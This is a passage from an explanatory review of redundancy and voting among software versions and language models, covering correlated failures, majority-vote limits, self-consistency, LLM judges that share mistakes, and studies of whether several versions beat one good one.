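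Nogueira and colleagues also simulated majority votes among three and five programs. The average reliability of a single program was 0.88, which rose to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five. They averaged these figures over problems; across all the programs that passed the entry test, about 68% passed every other test too. To find out how much the shared failures cost, they divided the actual gain from voting by the gain that independent failures would have produced:

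| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| From the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| In the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| From the same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From different kinds of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Voting achieved less than half of the possible gain, and using different models helped more than changing the language or the prompt. The least correlated pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. But the most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, scored 0.97, slightly below GPT-OSS alone at 0.98. These votes covered all of a problem's tests together, so the results don't show whether voting works less well on edge cases.

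### The same judges on easier and harder comparisons

Developers often use language models as judges that choose the better of two responses. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on two sets of such comparisons. The three judges were right 92% of the time on RewardBench and 71% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The other measures in the table follow from these accuracies and the published φ if the three judges are treated as equally accurate.

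| | RewardBench (easier) | PKU-SafeRLHF (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge is wrong | 8% | 29% |
| Excess over the baseline | 4.1 points | 12.4 points |
| Ratio to the baseline | 7.4 | 2.5 |
| Chance that the second is wrong if the first was | 60% | 72% |
| φ | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The excess triples and the ratio falls by two-thirds, but φ hardly changes. Its 95% intervals, 0.42 to 0.68 and 0.51 to 0.68, largely overlap. Other judges show no consistent trend either. For three Gemini models, accuracy fell from 87% to 65% and φ fell from 0.42 to 0.32. Five smaller open-weight models were about equally accurate on both sets, but their φ rose from 0.20 to 0.29, so the two sets must differ in something besides difficulty.

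Hossain and colleagues also checked whether difficulty could explain the strong link among the frontier judges, meaning the three above and the Gemini models. They used the open-weight judges to estimate how hard each comparison was. After they adjusted for difficulty, the average φ between frontier judges was almost unchanged on RewardBench, at 0.47, and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on PKU-SafeRLHF. But the open-weight judges were right only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so their estimates may not reflect what is hard for a much better judge. Wrong labels could also make accurate judges appear to fail together.

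Two other comparisons suggest that failures are at most slightly more strongly linked on harder inputs. Goel and colleagues' check on language models, described earlier, found them only slightly more similar on the hardest questions. *RELIC* (2025) asked models whether a string of symbols obeyed a set of grammar rules. As the rules and examples grew more complex, the models agreed modestly more about which examples were hard. Part of this increase may be arithmetic, because when every model gets nearly every simple example right, their results vary too little to show much agreement about which ones are hard.

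### When every model fails

Measures that compare two versions at a time can miss failures shared by a whole group. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of input. Versions A, B and C all fail on the first kind, and each of the other three kinds makes a different version fail alone. Each version then fails on half of all inputs, and each pair fails together on 25%, the rate expected if failures were independent, so φ is zero for every pair. But all three also fail together on 25% of inputs, twice the 12.5% expected under independence.

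Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%) from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Chen predicted a rate of only 2.1% to 2.3% from the tetrachoric correlations between pairs of models. A small group of problems too hard for any of the models would explain the gap, though Chen stresses that 17 is a small number.

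On a harder set of problems, all the models were wrong on 13 of 298, or 4.4%, which is a lower rate than on MATH-500. The predicted rate was too low by a factor of 8.3, compared with about 2.5 on MATH-500. The factor rose because the correlations between pairs of models were weaker, averaging 0.69 instead of 0.78, which made the predicted rate much lower. When Chen used the same correlation for both sets, the factor for the harder set fell to 3.3, so the original 8.3 overstates how much more strongly failures are linked on hard problems.

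The format of a test can also hide its hardest questions. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions from a benchmark called GPQA Diamond. When the models chose from four options, at least one model got each question right. When they had to write their own answers, every model got the same ten questions wrong. Even if no model in a large group can work out the answer to a multiple-choice question, at least one will probably guess it. If fifty models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong would be less than one in a million.

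### Confident mistakes shared across developers

Users often take agreement between systems as a sign that an answer is right. Agreement is less reliable on hard questions, even if the link between the systems is no stronger there. In the example with 10,000 easy and 10,000 hard inputs, suppose that every input is a yes-or-no question, so two versions that are both wrong give the same answer. Of the answers they agree on, 0.6% are wrong on the easy questions and 34% are wrong on the hard ones, even though φ is lower on the hard ones.

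The same thing happens when one model answers a question several times. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared sets of eight answers to medical questions. When all eight agreed, they were wrong 13.4% of the time on MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and 79.0% of the time on MedXpertQA, a set for experts. Because these were repeated attempts rather than answers from separately built systems, the result shows that repetition is a poor check on hard questions, but not that different companies' models share mistakes.

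*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) looked for confident mistakes shared by models from different developers, comparing OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Anthropic models on 46 GPQA questions. Each model answered every question many times, and its most common answer counted as its choice. The baseline in the last column comes from shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserves any general preference the model has for option A, B, C or D.

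| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

On the questions that both models got wrong, GPT-4.1 typically gave the same answer in 84–93% of attempts, and the Claude models did so in 70–87%. The shared errors were therefore mostly stable mistakes rather than chance matches between random guesses.

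The evidence is thin because each comparison rests on 12 to 15 questions. The result for Opus, the most capable of the three Claude models, was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Ding also notes that the answer key may be wrong for some questions. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions, and on one of these every model chose D while the answer key listed B. The baseline doesn't account for tempting wrong options. Since all the questions were hard, the study cannot show whether shared confident mistakes are more common on hard questions than on easy ones.

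*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined all six science problems on which four models gave the same answer and were marked wrong, and judged four to be genuine errors. For one of the six, every model gave the energy of a reaction as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key gave the same quantity as 11.44 kilojoules per gram. The models shared a convention about units, and a chemist might not call their answer wrong.

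Some models can answer a question correctly even when most of those that get it wrong choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But for 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so all 15 rarely failed on the same question.

### Weighting joint failures by damage

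All of these measures count every failure equally. To estimate the harm from joint failures, an engineer has to multiply the chance of each one by the damage it would do. If c(x) is the damage from a joint failure on input x, and two versions from the same population fail independently on each input, the average damage is:

E[θ² × c] = E[θ²] × E[c] + Cov(θ², c)

The covariance is positive if inputs where failure does more damage tend to be harder than average, and negative if they tend to be easier. Multiplying the joint failure rate by the average damage gives the correct expected damage from joint failures only if the covariance is zero.

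Suppose a bank uses two separately written programs to catch faulty payments, and loses money only when both miss the same faulty payment. The table shows the number of faulty payments of each type, per million.

| Type of payment | Number | θ | Both programs miss | Loss from each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990,000 | 0.001 | 1 | €50 | €50 |
| Unusual foreign address | 9,000 | 0.4 | 1,440 | €50 | €72,000 |
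| Very large | 1,000 | 0.05 | 2.5 | €1,000,000 | €2,500,000 |

Payments with unusual addresses cause 99.8% of the joint failures but only 3% of the losses. Very large payments cause the other 97% of the losses. If the bank halved the joint failures on unusual addresses, its joint failure rate would fall by half, but its losses would fall by only 1.4%.

The total depends heavily on how hard the large payments are, because θ is squared. If they were as hard as the unusual addresses, the bank would lose €160 million on them. If careful testing reduced their difficulty tenfold, to 0.005, the bank would lose €25,000 on them, less than it loses on unusual addresses.

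Some inputs where errors can do serious harm seem to be hard for several systems, such as the strongest cyclone winds for AI weather models and faint, possibly cancerous patches for the two commercial lung nodule detectors. In their study of skin lesions, Toups and colleagues left out a third model that called almost every lesion harmless and detected only 6% of the cancers. If they had included it, nearly all the failures shared by the three models would have been missed cancers, which usually do more harm than false alarms. That pattern would have come from the third model's bias, not from the difficulty of the images, but the patients would have been harmed either way.

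These examples do not establish a general rule. Developers can make systems more reliable on inputs where failure would do serious damage by testing those inputs more, as the bank might do with large payments. Researchers also seldom record how much damage each failure would do. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rarely documented facts, argues that common ways of evaluating models obscure rare but consequential failures.

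Such failures are hard to find by random sampling. A sample of 10,000 of the bank's faulty payments would include about ten very large ones, and the chance that at least one of those would get past both programs is about 2.5%. Testing 10,000 very large faulty payments would reveal about 25 joint failures. The bank could then weight that failure rate by how often such payments occur.

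## What voting and backup systems still gain

The bank in the last example avoids losing money if either of its two programs catches a faulty payment. A voter that passes on the majority output of three programs needs two of them to be right. The benefit of an extra version depends on how many versions must be right, as well as on how often they fail together.

### One working version or a majority

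One working version is enough when each version can by itself trigger the same safe action, such as shutting down a reactor. Voting suits tasks where the versions produce answers and the system has no other way to tell which is right.

The table shows both arrangements for the earlier example, in which 1% of inputs are hard and each version fails on 40% of hard inputs and 0.1% of easy ones.

| Arrangement | Fails when | Failures per million | If failures were independent |
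|---|---|---|---|
| One version | it fails | 4,990 | 4,990 |
| Majority of three | at least two fail | 3,523 | 74 |
| Either of two | both fail | 1,601 | 25 |
| Any of three | all three fail | 640 | 0.1 |

Three voters remove only 29% of a single version's failures. Two versions remove 68% if either is enough.

But if any version can act alone, an error in one version is enough to cause a wrong action, such as shutting down a healthy reactor. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports the same trade-off from using a language model in three ways to pick out members of the public in recordings of council meetings. Requiring two methods to agree gave the highest precision (93% of the speakers picked out were members of the public). Accepting anyone picked out by either of two methods gave the highest recall (85% of the members of the public were found). A vote among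 all three gave the best balance of the two.

When one kind of error does more harm than the other, a simple majority may not be the best rule. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 language models on four tasks to choose how many votes a committee should require. The best number can change when the models share errors.

### The formula for N voters

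Eckhardt and Lee worked out how often a majority vote fails among an odd number N of versions from one population. On an input with difficulty θ, each version fails independently with probability θ, and the vote fails if at least m = (N + 1) / 2 versions do. Averaging over inputs gives:

P(vote fails) = E[ Σ C(N, k) × θᵏ × (1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ ], summed from k = m to k = N

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k versions out of N. For three versions, the formula reduces to E[3θ² − 2θ³].

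Their main example uses the population described earlier, in which a single version fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. On the roughly 1% of inputs where any versions fail, θ ranges from 0.01 to 0.1, and each value is half as common as the next lower one.

If failures were independent, a majority vote of five versions would fail less than once in ten billion inputs. With this difficulty distribution, it fails about 2.3 times in a million. That is still about 90 times less often than a single version, but getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions instead of five.

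As voters are added, the hardest inputs cause a larger share of the remaining failures. Only one input in 100,000 has θ = 0.1, but these inputs cause 0.5% of a single version's failures and 31% of the failures that remain with 17 voters.

### When more voters make things worse

In that population, at most a tenth of versions fail on any input, so a vote among enough versions almost always succeeds. Voting makes failure more likely on inputs where most versions are wrong. If 60% of versions fail on an input, a vote among three fails 65% of the time and a vote among 21 fails 83% of the time.

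As N grows, the vote's failure rate therefore approaches the share of inputs with θ above one half, plus half the share with θ exactly one half. Suppose 10,000 in every million inputs have θ = 0.1, 4,000 have θ = 0.6, and no version fails on the rest.

| Number of voters | Failures where θ = 0.1 | Failures where θ = 0.6 | Total per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,400 | 3,400 |
| 3 | 280 | 2,592 | 2,872 |
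| 5 | 86 | 2,730 | 2,816 |
| 7 | 27 | 2,841 | 2,868 |
| 21 | 0 | 3,302 | 3,302 |
| Very many | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

Five voters do best here, and a very large committee does worse than a single version. The first few voters remove most of the failures on the easier inputs. After that, extra voters mainly add failures on the harder ones.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, derived a formula for the best number when there are two levels of difficulty. Let a share a of inputs have difficulty θ₁, below one half, and a share b have difficulty θ₂, above it. In these terms the formula is:

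best N = 2 × ln[ a(1 − 2θ₁) / (b(2θ₂ − 1)) ] / ln[ θ₂(1 − θ₂) / (θ₁(1 − θ₁)) ]

The formula applies when three voters do better than one and θ₁ is further from one half than θ₂. In the example, it gives 4.7, and the best odd number of voters is five.

Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting does at least as well on average as a single version if θ never exceeds one half. The table shows that an average failure rate below one half does not guarantee this. A system that needs only one working version fails with probability E[θᴺ], which never rises as N grows, whatever the values of θ.

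### Juries and repeated questions

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if jurors decide independently and each is right with the same probability above one half, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority vote. The chance of a right verdict approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority of a 21-member jury will be right 83% of the time.

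Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that jurors have the same chance of being right on every question. When some questions are harder than others, jurors can be right 60% of the time on average, yet most of them can be wrong on many of the harder questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, state the corrected result for language models. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one. For questions with two possible answers, this limit is the same as Eckhardt and Lee's.

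When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are scattered. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives an example with 12 wrong responses in the pool. A vote on a sample from the pool is right 20.5% of the time if all 12 are the same and 97.8% of the time if all 12 are different.

Developers often ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. It fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory closely, because repeated answers are independent once the question is fixed. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to check 500 factual claims, accuracy rose and then fell as they increased the number of calls from 2 to 1,000. On one claim, the model gave the right answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so a vote over many calls was almost sure to be wrong.

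Later work has found the same pattern in other models. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that, for small language models, voting over 64 answers had lower expected accuracy than giving a single answer on most problems in a hard science benchmark. Two low-compute methods for choosing which problems to vote on did not prevent this. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls the limit on voting accuracy a "modal ceiling" because extra samples cannot raise it.

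Small votes can also fail when no answer wins a majority. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) took five answers to each question and found that in 80–90% of the cases where voting did harm, the winning answer had at most two votes. In 42–67% of these cases, the right answer was among the five but lost the vote.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 open-weight models in teams of up to 30 copies. On school mathematics problems, one copy was right 34% of the time on average, and at least one of 30 copies was right 54% of the time. But going from two copies to 30 raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Their theory predicted vote accuracy to within half a percentage point on average.

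They also derived a limit on what voting can gain. Let p be a model's average accuracy on two-answer questions, and ρ the correlation between two of its answers being right, which is φ for repeated attempts. However many votes there are, accuracy can change by at most:

2 × p × (1 − p) × (1 − ρ)

For a model that is right 60% of the time with ρ = 0.8, voting can add at most 9.6 points. The measured gains were typically 11–21% of the limit. Most of the models tested answered before explaining their reasoning. The two that reasoned first had a lower ρ and gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from voting with 30 copies, so how a model answers affects how much voting helps.

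### Gains measured in 2026

Ron and colleagues used coding agents to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment, and voting produced a larger gain. They took a majority vote in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three from their 48 programs.

| Failures per million inputs | Single programs | Votes among three |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 387 | 131 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case | 10,469 | 419 |
| Share that never failed | 56% | 68% |

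Voting eliminated the 10,050 failures that belonged to the worst program alone, but not the 419 that came from the shared mistake about circles. In the earlier reconstruction of the data, 18 programs contain this mistake, and a vote fails on all 419 inputs whenever at least two of its three programs have it. This happens in 31% of groups, which accounts for nearly all of the average of 131 failures that remain after voting.

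The same reconstruction implies that five voters would lower the average only to about 111, while a pair that works if either program is correct would average 57. Without the Codex programs, almost half of the remaining programs would contain the circle mistake, and voting would barely reduce the failures caused by that mistake.

Ron and colleagues conclude that building several versions with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy. The averages support this when the alternative is a single program picked at random. But more than half of the programs never failed, and voting can be less reliable than using one of those alone. If one of them were grouped with two other programs chosen at random, the other two would outvote it on some inputs in about 14% of such groups.

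In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of 305 multiple-choice questions correctly. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and their average score of about 75%, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. The paper concludes that voting does not help, which is true for anyone who already knows which model is best.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user can reach that figure only with some way to recognise the right answer. One of the five questions that no model answered correctly referred to a document missing from the prompt, so another model would probably have failed on it too.

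Users can also let a second model overrule the vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that this can improve a weaker model's answers to competition mathematics questions, but did not show that it works better than using the more accurate model alone.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the accuracy of a panel of nine AI judges with what Condorcet's theorem predicts for independent voters. Each model was right about 68% of the time, and their majority was right 72% of the time. If they had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. In the council-meeting study, the vote of the three methods was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any one of them, and 24–30% of each method's errors were ones that neither of the others made.

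### Several versions or one good one

In 1997 the software researcher Les Hatton argued that a team with enough money for three programs does better to build all three and have them vote than to spend the money on improving one. In Knight and Leveson's data, a vote among three programs failed on average 19 times less often than one program. Spending the money on a single program would be better only if it reduced that program's failures by a larger factor. Hatton expected the advantage of voting to grow as programs became more reliable.

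Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, tested this expectation. They imitated a better development process by removing the worst of Knight and Leveson's programs one at a time. The advantage of voting fell from 19-fold to 7-fold after they removed four programs, then rose unevenly to as much as 92-fold as they removed more. That broadly fits Hatton's view, although the last figures are based on very few failures.

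NASA's later experiment, which tested twenty programs in six conditions, some with simulated sensor faults, suggests the opposite. Voting reduced failures 64-fold where single programs failed on about 6,400 inputs per million, but only halved them where single programs failed on 38 per million. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody can assume in advance that several versions will be better value than one. Neither experiment was designed to answer this question, as they acknowledge, and neither compared projects of equal cost.

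The size of the benefit also depends on how long the system runs. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, studied pairs of Knight and Leveson's programs, one from each university, in which the pair worked as long as either program did. On a single input, a pair was on average 64 times less likely to fail than one program. It was only ten times less likely to fail at least once over 10,000 inputs, and 3.5 times less likely over an unlimited run.

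The advantage shrinks because a long run exposes almost any fault, so the important question becomes whether a system fails on any input at all. In the experiment, 78% of single programs and 22% of pairs failed on at least one input, a 3.5-fold reduction. For an aircraft control system that must never fail catastrophically, this is closer to the relevant figure than the 64-fold reduction.

Bishop makes a similar calculation for votes among three programs. If each program is fault-free with probability p, at least two are fault-free with probability p²(3 − 2p). At p = 0.5 this is also 0.5, so voting gains nothing unless the faulty programs fail on different inputs. At p = 0.9, a single program has a 10% chance of being faulty, but the chance that at least two of the three are faulty is only 2.8%. Voting therefore offers the most protection to teams that already write good programs. For the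 coding agents, whose p was 0.56, the formula gives 59%, but 68% of the observed votes never failed. In the reconstruction, the share is higher than the formula gives because three of the 21 faulty programs failed on different inputs from the other 18.

Having several versions can also help developers find faults before the software is used. In one experiment with reactor protection programs, comparing the versions' outputs exposed 31 of 33 known faults. But Bishop notes that a single program would also improve if its developers spent the same resources on testing and analysing it.

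The case against Hatton is strongest when one system is clearly better than the rest and its users know which one it is, as with the models tested on Colombian law. Six of the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students never failed, and any one of them would have done better than most votes, but it took a million test inputs to identify them.

### Deliberately different methods

If a project builds several versions, requiring the teams to use different methods reduces joint failures to the extent that the methods have different hard inputs. Popov and colleagues found that this requirement has a further advantage, even if the methods share all their hard inputs.

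Suppose a project needs at least one of two programs to be reliable enough. Method A produces an inadequate program 5% of the time and method B 50% of the time, but nobody knows in advance which method is better. If the manager has each team use a different method, both programs are inadequate 2.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.5). If each team instead picks a method by tossing a coin, each program is inadequate 27.5% of the time, and both are inadequate 7.6% of the time.

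Leaving the choice to the teams gives a lower risk only if they pick the better method with probability above 1 / (1 + √k), where k is the better method's rate of inadequate programs divided by the other's. In this example, the threshold is 76%. The calculation assumes that the two projects succeed or fail independently and, as a worst case, that two inadequate programs always make an inadequate pair.

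Popov and colleagues illustrated the argument with C and Pascal programs for a mathematical problem called Factovisors. Both programs failed on the same input at least once in 2.3% of pairs chosen without regard to language, compared with 1.6% of pairs that combined the two languages. The rate was lower for mixed pairs because Pascal programs were faulty less often, and only three Pascal programs were faulty at all. When both programs in a pair were faulty, they were less likely to fail on separate inputs if their languages differed.

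Using different methods does not protect against a mistake in the specification. In an early German experiment that Bishop describes, specification faults made up 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Engineers can reduce this risk by having each system do a different job. In Canada's CANDU reactors, for example, two different computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms. Bishop suggests that such differences may be worth more than writing two programs to the same specification, since both programs could correctly implement the same wrong requirement.

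The structure of a task can also make programs with unrelated faults fail together. Suppose an alarm should sound if any of ten conditions holds. A program that wrongly finds the first condition false will still sound the alarm if another holds, so its mistake affects the output only when the other nine are false. If the other nine are false on 1% of inputs, two programs that make this mistake independently will fail together 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Bishop calls this hiding of mistakes *error masking* and notes that the launch interceptor problem has many such either-or steps. Changing the method inside each program does not remove the link, because the specification determines when a mistake can affect the output.

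### Different data and different developers

Machine-learning developers can also train their models on different data. In Bommasani and colleagues' experiments with census data, models trained on separate samples generally shared fewer failures, but the benefit shrank as the samples grew.

Combining models from different developers helps most when the answers are numbers that can be averaged. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked models for rough estimates of quantities and averaged the answers. Averaging five answers from a single model reduced the typical error, measured on a logarithmic scale, by only about 6%. Averaging one answer from each of five developers' models reduced it by 26%, from a factor of about 90 to a factor of about 28. This combined estimate was also more accurate than any of the five models alone.

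Averaging cannot cancel errors that are all in the same direction. After the researchers excluded questions with implausible reference answers, every model still erred in the same direction on 19% of the rest. Adding another developer's model would not help on these questions if it shared the bias. The same limit applies to rare facts missing from everyone's training data.

The council-meeting study shows that even a single model can give more varied answers. All three methods used the same model but gave it different examples. Varying the examples can correct mistakes that come from the examples themselves, but not mistakes the model makes whatever examples it sees.

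### Choosing versions by measured overlap

A buyer can test many systems and keep those that seldom fail together, instead of trying to create differences. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) explains why accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing which models to combine. It assumes equally accurate models whose errors are linked through underlying scores that follow a bell curve, as in the tetrachoric correlation described earlier. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and the correlation is 0.5, a majority vote will be wrong at least 12% of the time, however many models are used. At a correlation of 0.2, that minimum falls to 3%.

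Measured gains have been modest where one system is much better than the others. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried all 56 ways to choose five of their eight strongest models, picked the best group on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The group they picked most often was right 83.2% of the time, 22 points above its average member, but its strongest member alone was right 86.8% of the time.

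Equally good systems may share most of their mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) formed every jury of three from its five best AI judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. Choosing judges that make different mistakes might help more, but the paper points out that this requires knowing which questions each judge gets wrong, and users don't have that information once the judges are in service.

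In highly reliable systems, the overlap between failures is hard to measure. If two programs each fail on ten inputs per million and their failures are independent, both will fail together on one input in ten billion. Popov and colleagues note that a million tests without a joint failure cannot show whether the true rate is above or below that. Random tests also contain few rare inputs, so two programs that seem to fail on different inputs in testing may still fail together in an emergency the tests left out.

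### Stopping when versions disagree

A system can also compare the outputs of two versions and, if they disagree, stop or ask a person to decide. In the worked example at the start of this section, two versions would disagree on about 6,800 inputs per million. Both would be wrong on 1,601, and the check would miss those where they gave the same wrong output. A single version would give 4,990 wrong outputs per million with no warning.

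Stopping when versions disagree works well where stopping is safe, as it is for a train at a red signal. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so in the Airbus design that Bishop describes, if the two computers in a pair disagree, that pair shuts down and another pair with a different mix of software takes over. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that no safe state exists, so a detected failure still counts as a failure.

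Versions can also disagree when both are right. If two trains approach a junction, one program may stop the first train and another may stop the second. Both decisions are safe, but a system that treats any difference as a fault will raise an unnecessary alarm. Bishop warns that designers must also make the programs agree on a complete set of signals, because combining parts of two safe decisions may be unsafe.

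Agreement is least useful as a check when a shared mistake leads to the same output. Two of the coding agents' programs with the circle mistake would both report that three points do not fit in the circle when they do, so comparing their outputs would not reveal the error. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9% of them. A person who reviewed only the disagreements would miss those roughly 29 errors.
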